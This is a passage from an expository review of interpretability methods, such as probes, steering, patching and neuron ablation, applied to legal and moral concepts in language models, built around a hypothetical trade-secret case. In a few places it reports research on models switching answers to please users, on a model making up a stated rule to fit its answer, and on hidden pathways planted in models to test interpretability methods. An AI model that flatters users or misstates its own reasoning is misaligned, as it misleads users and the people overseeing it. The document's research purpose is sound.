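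Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, makes this comparison into a scale. (This is Pranjal Garg, who is not one of the researchers behind the storage bounds in the previous section.) The floor is the score that simple properties of the text can achieve, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe recovers this share of it:

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

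Garg applied the scale to four well-known probing studies. In one, probes predicted users' age, gender, education and social status from a chat model's activations with an accuracy of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier given only fragments of the text scored 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations came from role-play designed to reveal these attributes, so the scores can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents them. The early Othello probe for black and white pieces did even worse by this standard, with 74 per cent accuracy compared with 80 per cent for a classifier that used who had placed each piece but ignored every later flip.

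A probe with several layers of its own could also compute a concept that the language model never computed. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. They gave each word a random label and trained a probe to predict it. If a probe learns the random labels about as well as the real ones, it is powerful enough to learn nearly anything, so its success with the real ones is weak evidence that the model computed the concept. For legal texts, a researcher could label each industry at random, with aerospace as positive and textiles as negative, and see whether the probe learns those labels as easily as it learns F16.

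### Twenty-six legal factors in three models

Zhang and Ashley trained linear probes for all 26 CATO factors. Because real cases mix many factors, they used artificial passages of two to four sentences, each meant to express one factor. Tencent's Hy3 model wrote most of the passages, which vary in industry, type of information and style. DeepSeek-V4-Flash checked every passage against all 26 definitions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 settled disagreements. Zhang and Ashley kept a passage only if the checks confirmed its factor and found no others, apart from those that follow from it. This left 6,992 passages with a factor, between 217 and 324 for each factor, and 901 with none. In a human audit done blind to the models' labels, the human labels matched the models' on 217 of 220 passages.

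Zhang and Ashley tested three small base models: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B. Base models have learned only to predict text and have not had the further training, called post-training, that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers averaged each passage's activations over its tokens at about a quarter, half and three quarters of the model's depth. They trained the probes on 3,932 passages and tested them on 3,961, and put passages that were generated together in the same set.

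For every factor in every model, the best of the three layers gave an AUC between 0.998 and 1.000. Zhang and Ashley chose the best layer using the test passages, which inflates the scores slightly, but this can make little difference when the scores are so high.

They then asked how much of this information a few sparse-autoencoder features contain. For each factor, they picked the one feature or the five features that best separated the training passages, and trained a new classifier on those alone. The table gives the mean AUC over all 26 factors at each model's middle layer.

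| Classifier's input | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random features | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| One selected feature | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| Five selected features | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

F14 (the defendant used restricted materials) was the hardest factor to read from a single feature. Even at the best layer, one feature reached only 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the model, while five features together reached about 0.97.

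Random features are a weak baseline because some of those drawn are inactive on these passages. An AUC of 0.95 also overstates how useful a feature would be for search, since each factor has about 135 test passages with it and roughly 3,800 without it. At 0.95, the average passage with the factor ranks below 5 per cent of those without it, or about 190 passages. A lawyer who searched with that feature would find more false matches than true ones near the top of the list.

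Zhang and Ashley looked for features whose activity differed most in either direction. A selected feature may therefore be *less* active when the factor is present, which is another reason not to call the selected feature "the F16 feature". When they repeated the selection in Qwen3-8B on resampled training passages, the five selected features stayed largely the same for 22 factors. For the other four, which include F2 (the bribed employee), the selected features came from a set of eight or nine, and the classifiers stayed accurate.

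### Facts and wording

The TF-IDF classifier, which uses only words and pairs of adjacent words, also scored almost perfectly on these passages. This puts the floor close to the ceiling on Garg's scale, so the probes had almost no room to score above it. Zhang and Ashley accept that their result shows factor information is readable "without separating it from the wording that expresses it". The models may well represent the factors, but a probe that detected only typical phrases would have scored about the same.

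This is probably partly because a single model wrote most of the passages to express a known factor, and it is likely to reuse phrases. Two of the four sample passages for F19 (no security measures) use the same sentence to describe the company's carelessness.

In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature is the best single feature for both F16 ("could be reverse engineered") and F25 ("was reverse engineered"), with AUCs of 0.958 and 0.951. In the two other models, the best features for these factors differ. Someone who used the shared feature to check whether the model represents Dorn's defence could not tell whether it represents something Dorn might have done or something Dorn did.

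The AUCs are high despite this problem because of which passages were used as negatives. For F16, Zhang and Ashley left out passages whose factor implies F16. This presumably excluded the F25 passages, so the F16 classifier never had to tell the two factors apart. For F25, the F16 passages were included but made up only about 3.5 per cent of the negatives. A classifier could rank every F16 passage above every F25 passage and still reach an AUC of about 0.96 if it ranked everything else correctly.

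The full activations do better. A probe with an AUC of at least 0.998 made few ranking errors of any kind, and by the same arithmetic it must have ranked F25 passages above F16 passages more than nine times in ten. The activations therefore separate the two factors, but the separation could reflect either the legal difference or the difference between the words "could have" and "did".

### A test that changes the facts and keeps the words

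Zhang and Ashley propose adding contrastive passages, which change the legal facts rather than the wording. One of their suggestions is a passage in which someone other than the plaintiff takes the security measures. For *Pell v. Dorn*, a pair could look like this:

- Pell sued Dorn. Pell had locked its drawings in a safe, while Dorn had left its drawings on an open shelf.
- Pell sued Dorn. Dorn had locked its drawings in a safe, while Pell had left its drawings on an open shelf.

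F6 (the plaintiff adopted security measures) is present only in the first passage. Both passages contain exactly the same words, so a classifier that counts single words must give them the same score. Counting pairs of adjacent words helps very little if each example uses new company names. A probe that consistently scores the first passage higher must be using information about who did what.

Reverse engineering needs passages in which the familiar phrase and the legal fact come apart:

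| Passage | F16 | F25 |
|---|---|---|
| Dorn's engineers could have taken Pell's valve apart, but they never did. | Yes | No |
| Dorn's engineers took Pell's valve apart, as any buyer could have. | Yes | Yes |
| Dorn reverse engineered a pump. Pell's valve is welded shut, and cutting it open destroys the parts inside. | No | No |
| With a gauge and a free afternoon, any buyer could have learned the valve's dimensions. | Yes | No |

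If the F16 probe gives the third passage a high score, it is responding to the phrase "reverse engineered". If it gives the fourth a low score, it cannot detect the fact without the phrase.

To run the test, researchers would train the probe on ordinary passages, fix its weights, and count how often it scores the passage with the factor higher than the matching passage without it. Guessing would be right half the time. They should not train the probe on the contrastive passages, because it could learn whatever regularities those passages share. Lawyers should write the labels, or at least check them, because a layperson could miss the legal effect of a small change in the facts.

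### Moral concepts

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, ran a test of this kind on moral content. The test used 200 pairs of sentences that describe the same action but differ in one or two mild words. In one pair, a woman lies to her parents either to "protect" or to "humiliate" her younger brother. Other pairs differ in the person affected, the consequence or the roles. A word classifier was right 63 per cent of the time on new pairs.

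The harder test was to train on three of these four groups and test on the fourth, which shares almost no contrasting words with the others. A probe on the small model OLMo-2 1B was right 85 per cent of the time, and the word classifier only 60 per cent. The probe had learned something more general than a list of words.

But the probe may have learned how pleasant the words are rather than whether an act is moral. "Protect", "safe" and "innocent" are pleasant words, while "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are unpleasant. A word classifier has no information about the similarity between "safe" and "protect", but a language model's activations do. Vectors for individual words also contain this information, so they would make a stronger baseline. One pair shows why this matters for law. A judge accepts a gift to free either an "innocent" or a "guilty" prisoner, and the dataset treats the first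 version as the moral one, although a lawyer would call both bribery.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), Reblitz-Richardson asked whether a model distinguishes kinds of moral concern. Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology, divides moral judgment into foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. For each foundation, a probe was trained to tell moral sentences from matched neutral ones. All six probes reached 100 per cent accuracy at their best layer, but each was tested on at most 16 sentences. Even a perfect score on 16 sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of 79 per cent.

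The angles between the probes' directions are more informative. The average cosine between the six moral directions was 0.26, so they overlap but are far from identical. Six probes for unrelated concepts, such as tense and grammaticality, averaged 0.013. The moral probes therefore have something in common, which might be morality but might also be emotion, because sentences about betrayal and cruelty are more emotional than their neutral partners. The study did not include a set of emotional but non-moral sentences, the control that would separate the two.

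Further probes covered dilemmas in which two foundations conflict. In one example, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. These probes averaged 94 per cent at their best layers, with only about four test examples per type of dilemma. The comparison texts were again neutral, so a probe could succeed by detecting that the text contains a moral conflict, without showing which side the model favours. The same problem arises in *Pell v. Dorn*, where a model could represent both the bribe and the possibility of reverse engineering without giving either its proper weight.

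Scores are much lower on text that people wrote for their own purposes. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for five moral foundations, using about 200 short scenarios for each, and then used them to score Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In seven base models, every direction separated the posts to some degree, but the lowest AUCs were just above 0.55, even at the best layer. The drop has several causes, including a simpler method and the change from tidy scenarios to online arguments. Moving a probe from the three-sentence stories it was trained on to a real case file is at least as large a change.

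### Before and after post-training

Yu and colleagues also compared the base models with their post-trained versions. The moral directions already existed in the base models, and post-training strengthened some and weakened others. After post-training, Llama-3.1-8B separated care more clearly, while Qwen2.5-7B separated all five foundations less clearly.

A 2026 experiment on constitutional law had a different result. It used 49 landmark US Supreme Court cases, including *Roe v. Wade* and *Brown v. Board of Education*. Claude Opus 4.5 scored how much each of five principles had driven the court's opinion: free expression, equal protection, due process, federalism, and privacy or liberty. The researcher then gave open models from several families, the smallest with 3 billion parameters, a prompt containing the facts of each case, a list of the five principles and a question about how the court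 should rule. The researcher tried to predict the scores from the activation at the prompt's last token using a regression, which works like a probe but predicts a number instead of a category.

As a control, the researcher shuffled the scores between cases and ran the regression again. In every post-trained model except Qwen 2.5 32B, the real scores gave better predictions than the shuffled ones more than 99 per cent of the time. In the base models, the real scores did not consistently do better. The signal was also stronger in later layers, which the researcher took as a sign that the models were combining information from across the text instead of matching keywords.

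Base models may already represent legal concepts, and post-training could change where that information appears without creating it. Zhang and Ashley found information about all 26 factors in base models, but they averaged over whole passages. Results may differ at the last token of a prompt, where a model prepares the first word of its reply. A base model has not learned to answer questions, so it may not assemble the relevant principles there, even if it represented them while processing the facts.

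The choice of famous cases is a more serious problem. A model that has read hundreds of discussions of *Roe v. Wade* can associate it with privacy without analysing the facts. Invented cases would avoid this, and a researcher could change one fact at a time to see whether the predicted principle changes. Forty-nine cases are also very few for a regression on thousands of activations, although the shuffled scores guard against results due purely to chance.

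### Obligation and permission

Most legal rules require, permit or forbid conduct, so a probe for obligation would be at least as useful to a lawyer as one for loyalty or care. The evidence on obligation comes from models' answers rather than their activations. In *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025), researchers asked models whether sentences expressed an obligation. Adding words of obligation increased the share of "yes" answers on every morality dataset they tested.

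A probe could easily take the same shortcut. "Dorn must return the drawings" states an obligation, while "the drawings must be in the safe" is a guess about where they are. "Dorn has no right to keep the drawings" expresses much the same duty as the first sentence without using "must". A good probe would group the first and third sentences, while a keyword detector would group the first and second. The word "may" is also ambiguous, because "Dorn may keep the drawings" can mean either that Dorn is allowed to keep them or that it might.

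### Truth

Researchers have probed truth much more than any legal concept. A reliable truth probe would be useful because it could flag a statement of law that the model represents as false. Some evidence suggests that such probes detect much more than wording. Garg re-examined probes that an earlier study had trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations. The probes classified 97 per cent of the translations correctly, compared with 49 per cent for a classifier trained only on the text of the same statements. The text classifier scored 97 to 99 per cent when it was tested on number comparisons instead.

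How well a probe works depends heavily on the layer it reads. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10, probes that were almost perfect on the affirmative statements had an AUC near 0 on the negated ones. They had learned something like whether the city and the country belong together, which reverses the right answer when the sentence contains "not". Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

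A statement's truth is harder to read from a model's activations when the model has to work it out than when it can recall it. Each statement in one set gave an exact number for how many of five listed cities were in a given country. A probe trained on the same task with two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on these statements, while a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. Multi-step arithmetic was similarly difficult. "Pell had a trade secret" is closer to these cases than to "Paris is in France", because its truth depends on several facts and how they combine.

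The best direction for reading truth also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, that direction became almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. A probe trained on plain statements may therefore fail when a lawyer asks the model to check a draft.

Many truth probes also lose accuracy on new datasets. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to recognise correct answers to easy science questions. Its accuracy was 84 per cent on new questions of the same kind and 71 per cent on average on eight other datasets. The accuracy of another probe, trained on yes-or-no questions about short texts, fell from 84 per cent to 51. Damirchi and colleagues attribute these drops to vocabulary specific to each dataset. *Generalizable Probes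 for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) lists other possible confounds from earlier research, including answer length and cues in the question.

Their alternative uses the changes in activations from each layer to the next, for every token. Trained on the science questions, it averaged 76 per cent on the other datasets, but only 53 per cent with the yes-or-no questions. The classifier is a neural network with almost five million parameters, so control tasks would be needed to show how much of the improvement comes from it and how much from the language model.

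*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether different kinds of truth share a direction in a model's activations. It uses true and false statements of five types: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Ethical statements counted as true if they described behaviour that people generally accept, such as telling a jury the correct information. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one type had AUCs above 0.95 on that type and also worked well on the other four.

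A probe trained on facts about geography or triangles can rank honest testimony above perjury. The model may have a general representation of correctness that covers both facts and conduct. Alternatively, the probe may detect how ordinary a statement is, since true statements and decent behaviour are both more common in text than their opposites. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises the same concern about its own truth probes, which may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. The difference matters for legal advice because a bad argument from a well-known rule can sound more ordinary than the correct answer.

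Ying and colleagues also tested whether probes could detect a model changing its answer to please the user. They asked a model science and mathematics questions, then asked again, adding that the user believed a different answer and had, for example, a PhD in the subject. When the model switched to the user's answer, probes trained on the five types of truth mostly failed to detect it, with AUCs of about 0.55. A probe trained on all the types together, including this one, did well. The activations therefore contained the information, but a probe detected it only if its training included examples of the same behaviour.

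Post-training seems to make this failure worse. In the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on four of the types (all but the ethical one) reached an AUC of 0.74 on the switched answers, compared with 0.62 in the chat version. A similar failure could occur when a lawyer tells a model which side they represent. If the model then says that Dorn's ability to take the valve apart defeats Pell's claim, a probe trained on ordinary facts could easily miss that the model would have told Pell's lawyer the opposite.

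## Changing a concept to see whether the answer depends on it

To find out whether a model's verdict in *Pell v. Dorn* depends on F16, and not only whether a probe can detect F16, researchers change the model's activations as it runs and compare its answers. They call such a change an intervention. If removing the signal for F16 changes the answer, and equally large changes to the activations that are unrelated to F16 do not, the model probably used F16.

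### Ablation, steering and patching

Let *h* be the activation at one layer and token position, and let *d* be a vector of length 1 in the direction that represents the concept. The strength of the concept in the activation is *h*·*d*, the sum of the numbers in *h* weighted by the numbers in *d*.

Ablation removes the concept:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*d*) *d*

Steering adds a chosen amount *α* of the direction:

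*h*′ = *h* + *α* *d*

Patching replaces the activation with *s*, the activation that the model computed at the matching place in another text:

*h*′ = *s*

Researchers can also patch a single direction. The activation then takes its strength along *d* from the other text and keeps everything else:

*h*′ = *h* + (*s*·*d* − *h*·*d*) *d*

To ablate a neuron, they set its output to zero or to its average over ordinary texts.

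Suppose a toy model has the activation (4, 3) just before it outputs a decision in *Pell v. Dorn*. Its direction for F16 is (0.6, 0.8), so the strength of F16 is 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8. The rest of the model subtracts twice the second number from the first and outputs "Pell" if the result is positive. The result is 4 − 6 = −2, so the model outputs "Dorn". The text for patching describes the same case, except that nobody can open the valve without destroying it. The model's activation on this text is (3, 0.5), which gives an F16 strength of 2.2.

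| Intervention | New activation | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 3) | −2 | Dorn |
| Ablation of F16 | (1.12, −0.84) | 2.8 | Pell |
| Steering with *α* = −3 | (2.2, 0.6) | 1 | Pell |
| Patching the whole activation | (3, 0.5) | 2 | Pell |
| Patching F16 only | (2.44, 0.92) | 0.6 | Pell |

All four interventions change the verdict, so the toy model used F16, though they don't show which legal mistake it made.

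A real model's remaining layers are far more complicated than one subtraction, so researchers have to rerun them after each change. An unfinished student draft, *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), has a small example with GPT-2 Large. The prompt gives four question marks as the response to "yellow" and three exclamation marks as the response to "blue", then ends with "yellow:". The model gave the question marks a probability of 0.53 and the exclamation marks 0.19. When the researchers added random noise to the first "yellow", the probabilities became 0.32 and 0.35. They then copied activations from the clean run into the noisy run, one place at a time. This restored the original answer best at the word "yellow" and, in late layers, at the last few tokens. The information evidently started at the word and had moved to the end of the prompt by the time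 the model answered.

### Comparing a model with a stated algorithm

Patching becomes more informative when researchers first write down how they think the model works. Suppose that Pell wins if it guarded its drawings and Dorn either bribed someone or stole them. A model could compute this in at least two ways:

- Algorithm A decides whether Dorn used improper means, which covers both bribery and theft, and then checks whether Pell guarded the drawings.
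- Algorithm B checks for guarded drawings together with bribery, then for guarded drawings together with theft, and finds for Pell if either check succeeds.

The two algorithms agree on every possible case, so telling which one the model follows takes more than its verdicts, and an interchange intervention can do it. The researchers use two cases that Dorn wins. In the first, Pell guarded its drawings and Dorn bought a valve and measured it. In the second, Pell published its drawings and Dorn bribed an engineer. The researchers run the model on the first case and replace the part of the activation that they believe holds "improper means" with the same part from the second. If the model follows algorithm A, it should now answer "Pell", because algorithm A combines the guarded drawings from the first case with the improper means from the second. Algorithm B has no variable for improper means.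 It checks for guarded drawings and bribery together, and that check fails in both cases, so swapping its result leaves the answer at "Dorn".

Researchers repeat this for many pairs of cases and measure how often the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts, which they call the interchange intervention accuracy. If it is high for every variable, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the model, meaning a simpler description that still predicts what happens when someone changes parts of the model.

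It is difficult to find the part of the activation that matches a variable. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns this part by adjusting a set of directions until swapping along them produces the predicted answers. Researchers can also take the directions from the Jacobian lens, which links activations to words. Because DAS optimises for the predicted answers, it may produce them in a way the model never uses, and with enough freedom in the matching it can fit any algorithm to any network.

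The student draft also uses patching to test whether a model states the rule it used or makes one up to fit its answer. A small Llama 3.1 model sorted objects by a hidden rule, such as "blue or a circle", and then stated the rule. If one internal rule produced both the sorting and the statement, changing that rule should change both. In the two cases shown, patching often changed how the model sorted an object but never changed the rule it stated. When the researchers switched the model's answer from "true" to "false", or the reverse, before it stated the rule, the stated rule changed about 90 per cent of the time. The model seems to have made up a rule to fit its answer. But the patching result comes from one run per rule, on a model too small to do the task reliably.

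### What a sound test reports

A large enough disturbance will change almost any answer, so a changed answer means little without the details of the intervention. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) is a good example of what to report. Raj tested seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and hallucination, in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each direction was the difference between the model's average activations on answers that show the behaviour and on answers that don't. Raj chose the layer and strength using a second set of examples, then measured the results on a third set that was not used for those choices.

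The size of the change has to be measured relative to the layer's activations, because activations are much longer vectors in some layers than in others. Raj divides the length of the added vector by the average length of the activations at that layer.

Raj then compared 109 steering settings with three kinds of control: random directions of the same length, directions computed from the same examples with the labels shuffled, and random directions scaled until they disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction did. The third was the most demanding. The real directions raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while all three kinds of control had an average effect close to zero, so the effect came from the real directions rather than from disrupting the model in general.

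Side effects were the bigger problem. Raj limited how many percentage points each setting could lower scores by on three general benchmarks. With a one-point limit, 24 settings looked usable at first, but only 9 of them both steered the model and stayed within the limit on new data. With a three-point limit, 40 of 55 did. Even these settings lowered scores on grade-school mathematics, which was not one of the three benchmarks, by 10 points on average, though the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 conditions.

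Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour affects 66 others in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. In three models, between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs they tested showed a significant effect. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Much of the side effect came from a single pattern, in which steering made answers either longer and more elaborate or shorter. An experimenter who steers along a supposed F16 direction could easily get more cautious, wordier opinions and mistake the change in tone for a change in legal reasoning.

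These effects are hard to predict from the directions alone. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where steering either concept significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent of cases. The angle between two directions is the same in either order, so it cannot predict this difference, and the best measure of similarity explained at most 23 per cent of the variation. A researcher who finds that the directions for F16 and bribery are at right angles still has to check whether changing one affects the other. Ong and colleagues did better by using unsteered text to learn how a change passes through the layers. They correctly predicted whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease 68 to 78 per cent of the time.

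### Right answers by the wrong route

An intervention can also create an activation that no real text would produce. For example, since F25 implies F16, removing F16 but not F25 produces a combination the model has never processed, and its response may reveal nothing about ordinary cases. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves, for a simple setting, that exchanging single numbers between natural activations must eventually create unnatural ones. It also finds that three common techniques, including sparse autoencoders, produce such activations.

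Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether this matters in practice by adding hidden pathways to four models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so the models' answers stayed the same, but an unusual activation could switch them on. One task was to continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off again, so they knew which interventions had succeeded only because of the pathways.

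On the pronoun task, when DAS could use one of the three more conspicuous kinds of pathway, that pathway supplied most of the margin in 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes. A researcher would have reported high interchange accuracy and concluded that DAS had found the model's own representation of gender.

Checking whether the altered activation looked natural did not help. On this task, false successes, which relied on a hidden pathway, were typically closer to natural activations than genuine ones. For a better check, Liu and Chen restricted each neuron in later layers to its range in ordinary runs that give the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This separated false successes from genuine ones with an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed neurons outside their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual,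 the AUC in the three larger models was between 0.39 and 0.70.

In unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on a grammar task, where the figure was about 30 per cent when DAS had to avoid the most obvious directions. But the check detects almost none of the unusual combinations, so nobody knows how common those are. A legal experiment would be at greater risk than a pronoun task, because the concept is harder to locate and the search has more room to find a shortcut.

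### How well steering works

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of making two Gemma 2 models include a given concept in their answers. Simply asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any method that changed activations, and sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the features had poor labels. They steer by setting a feature's value *f* to a chosen value *a*:

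*h*′ = *h* + (*a* − *f*) *d*

They matched features to the tags that people had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites that includes one for law, instead of using labels written by a language model. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several of the sites, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, a light form of retraining, but usually less well than prompting. A random sample of features with their published labels performed about as badly as Wu and colleagues had reported.

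This is evidence that some readable features affect what a model writes. But the benchmark gives higher scores to answers that include the concept, such as a poem that mentions baseball. A feature that makes a model mention reverse engineering would score well even if it had no effect on who the model says should win a trade-secret case. Prompting also doesn't reveal which internal parts the model uses, so its better scores matter more for controlling a model than for explaining it.

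Average effects also hide variation between examples. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, where earlier research had found that steering could have no effect on some examples or the opposite of the intended effect. Steering was more reliable for a behaviour when the training pairs differed in similar directions, and when the direction cleanly separated examples with the behaviour from those without it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) classifies individual failures. In the most common type, which made up 30 to 90 per cent of failures, the prompt's activation pointed away from the steering direction, which the paper interprets as the model not representing the concept for that prompt. A direction for F16 that works on average over 200 cases may therefore have no effect in *Pell v.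 Dorn*.

The effect of steering can also depend on the form of the answer. Raj's directions came from questions with two possible answers, but a model then scored longer, free-form replies from 0 to 4. The flattery score rose as intended, from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 with none and 2.77 with positive steering. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08. A legal concept that controls a one-word verdict may not control a written opinion in the same way.

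### Features that look alike

Features with nearly identical descriptions can have different effects. In preliminary work from May 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features active on the word "green". Both had mostly green-related examples and promoted green-related words. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "green" to "red", but suppressing the second did not change the answer. The second feature concerned the numerical codes for colours in software. When the team asked for green's code instead, suppressing that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

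The team could tell the two apart by looking at which later features each one influences. They then tested whether this information helps more generally, using ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely they were to be the one that did. It scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions and 0.355 when it also had the list of later features, where 0 means it always ranked the right feature first and 0.5 is the score expected from random ordering. The list improved the rankings, but Opus still often put the wrong feature first.

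A model could similarly have one feature for reverse engineering as a technique and another for reverse engineering as a defence. Both might be active throughout *Pell v. Dorn*. A researcher who suppressed only the first and saw no change in the answer could wrongly conclude that the model did not use F16.

### Erasing legal concepts

In *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction* (2024), Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh made an early attempt to remove legal concepts from a model. They trained LEGAL-BERT, an older kind of language model that classifies texts instead of writing them, to predict the outcomes of European Court of Human Rights cases. They then erased 27 concepts, one at a time, by changing the model's activations until a linear classifier could no longer detect the concept. Erasing a concept made no statistically significant difference to the predictions,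 and they concluded that such models are not reliably grounded in legal reasoning.

The conclusion may be right, but this experiment is weak support for it. For 11 of the 20 concepts in the larger set, the classifier had correctly identified no positive test cases before the erasure, so removing a signal it couldn't find was unlikely to change much. The model was also poor at the hardest part of its task, recognising claims that the court had rejected, so it had little legal skill to lose.

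### Switching off the neurons for a legal task

Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, went looking for neurons that legal tasks depend on. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the probability of the correct answer changes with that activation:

score = *a* × ∂*P*/∂*a*

This score estimates how much probability the correct answer would lose if the neuron's output were zero. They averaged the scores over training questions, set the outputs of the top 0.5 per cent of neurons to zero, and tested the model on new questions. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. They tested seven open models on seven tasks, three of them legal. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on the task from the LexGLUE collection, a set of multiple-choice questions about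 US case law.

| Model | Unchanged | Top neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67.8 | 0.2 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.8 | 0.2 | 71.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.3 | 7.2 | 62.6 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 11.8 | 1.4 | 37.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.0 | 15.0 | 46.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 48.8 | 4.2 | 60.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.4 | 0.0 | 64.4 |

Qwen3-8B's score of 0.2 per cent suggests that the model had mostly stopped giving valid answers. If it had lost only its knowledge of law, it could still have guessed, which would score 20 per cent with five options and 10 per cent with ten. The scoring method makes such a failure likely, because a neuron that helps the model to produce any answer in the required form also raises the probability of the correct one. The contrast is therefore not strong evidence that the model keeps its legal knowledge in about 5,500 neurons.

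The random control, which switched off randomly chosen neurons, raised accuracy by 11 to 27 percentage points in five of the seven models. This doesn't add legal knowledge, so it more likely changed how often the models answered in the form the scoring program expected. If so, the unchanged scores don't measure legal ability very well either.

Results from the other tasks support the same conclusion. In both Qwen3 models, switching off the neurons for one task reduced performance on nearly all the others to almost zero, including mathematics and translation. Onami and colleagues then left on the neurons that were important for all seven tasks (316 in Qwen3-8B). Switching off a task's remaining neurons then largely affected only that task. This is better evidence of specialisation, because a model that still answers multiple-choice questions about medicine has not lost the general ability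 to pick an option. The neurons could still be specific to the layout, length or language of one benchmark.

Researchers could also report how many answers were valid and how accurate the valid ones were. They could test the same legal questions in a different format, and questions on other subjects in the LexGLUE format. If the neurons carry legal knowledge, switching them off should lower accuracy on the legal questions in both formats but not on the other questions.

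Onami and colleagues also found that the neurons for the Chinese, US and Swiss legal tasks overlap more than most, and that in three models, impairing one legal task had a slight tendency to impair the others. They suggest that some neurons are used for law across countries. In several models, however, the legal neurons also overlapped substantially with those for medicine and everyday physics, so some of them may be used for multiple-choice reasoning in general.

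### Steering moral judgments

Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 284 pairs of unfinished moral sentences, such as "Lying to save lives is morally …" and "Lying to save face is morally …". For each pair, they subtracted one sentence's last-token activation from the other's, scaled the difference to a chosen strength, and added it while the model processed the first sentence. They measured the margin between permissive words such as "acceptable" and restrictive ones such as "wrong".

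A pair counted as a success if the margin moved in the expected direction by more than 0.078. This threshold came from neutral prompts about subjects such as the weather, where 95 per cent of the shifts were smaller. The figures below are the share of pairs that succeeded at each strength.

| Strength | −1.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (%) | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 20.1 |

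The threshold is set so that 5 per cent of the shifts on neutral prompts exceed it in one direction or the other. At five of the six strengths, the moral sentences did no better than the neutral prompts. They did better at a strength of 1.2, but Liga and Yu tested the neutral prompts only at strengths up to 1.0, so they had no proper comparison for their best result. They also acknowledge that they chose the best strength using the same pairs on which they reported its result.

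A shift of 0.078 is small. If the margin compares two single words, the shift changes the odds between them by about 8 per cent. The model preferred the permissive word in 253 of the 284 pairs before steering and in 278 at the best steering strength.

The results for single neurons look far stronger, but a "flip" here seems to mean that the margin moved by more than a threshold. For neurons that threshold was half as high, at 0.039, which is a change of about 4 per cent in the odds. A flip can't mean that the model changed from "wrong" to "acceptable", because all but 31 pairs already favoured the permissive side. Liga and Yu picked the neurons in two late layers whose activations differed most between the two sentences. Changing one neuron per layer flipped 89.1 per cent of the pairs, and changing five or ten flipped all of them. Reversing the change reversed the effect almost as often with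 one neuron, and every time with five or ten.

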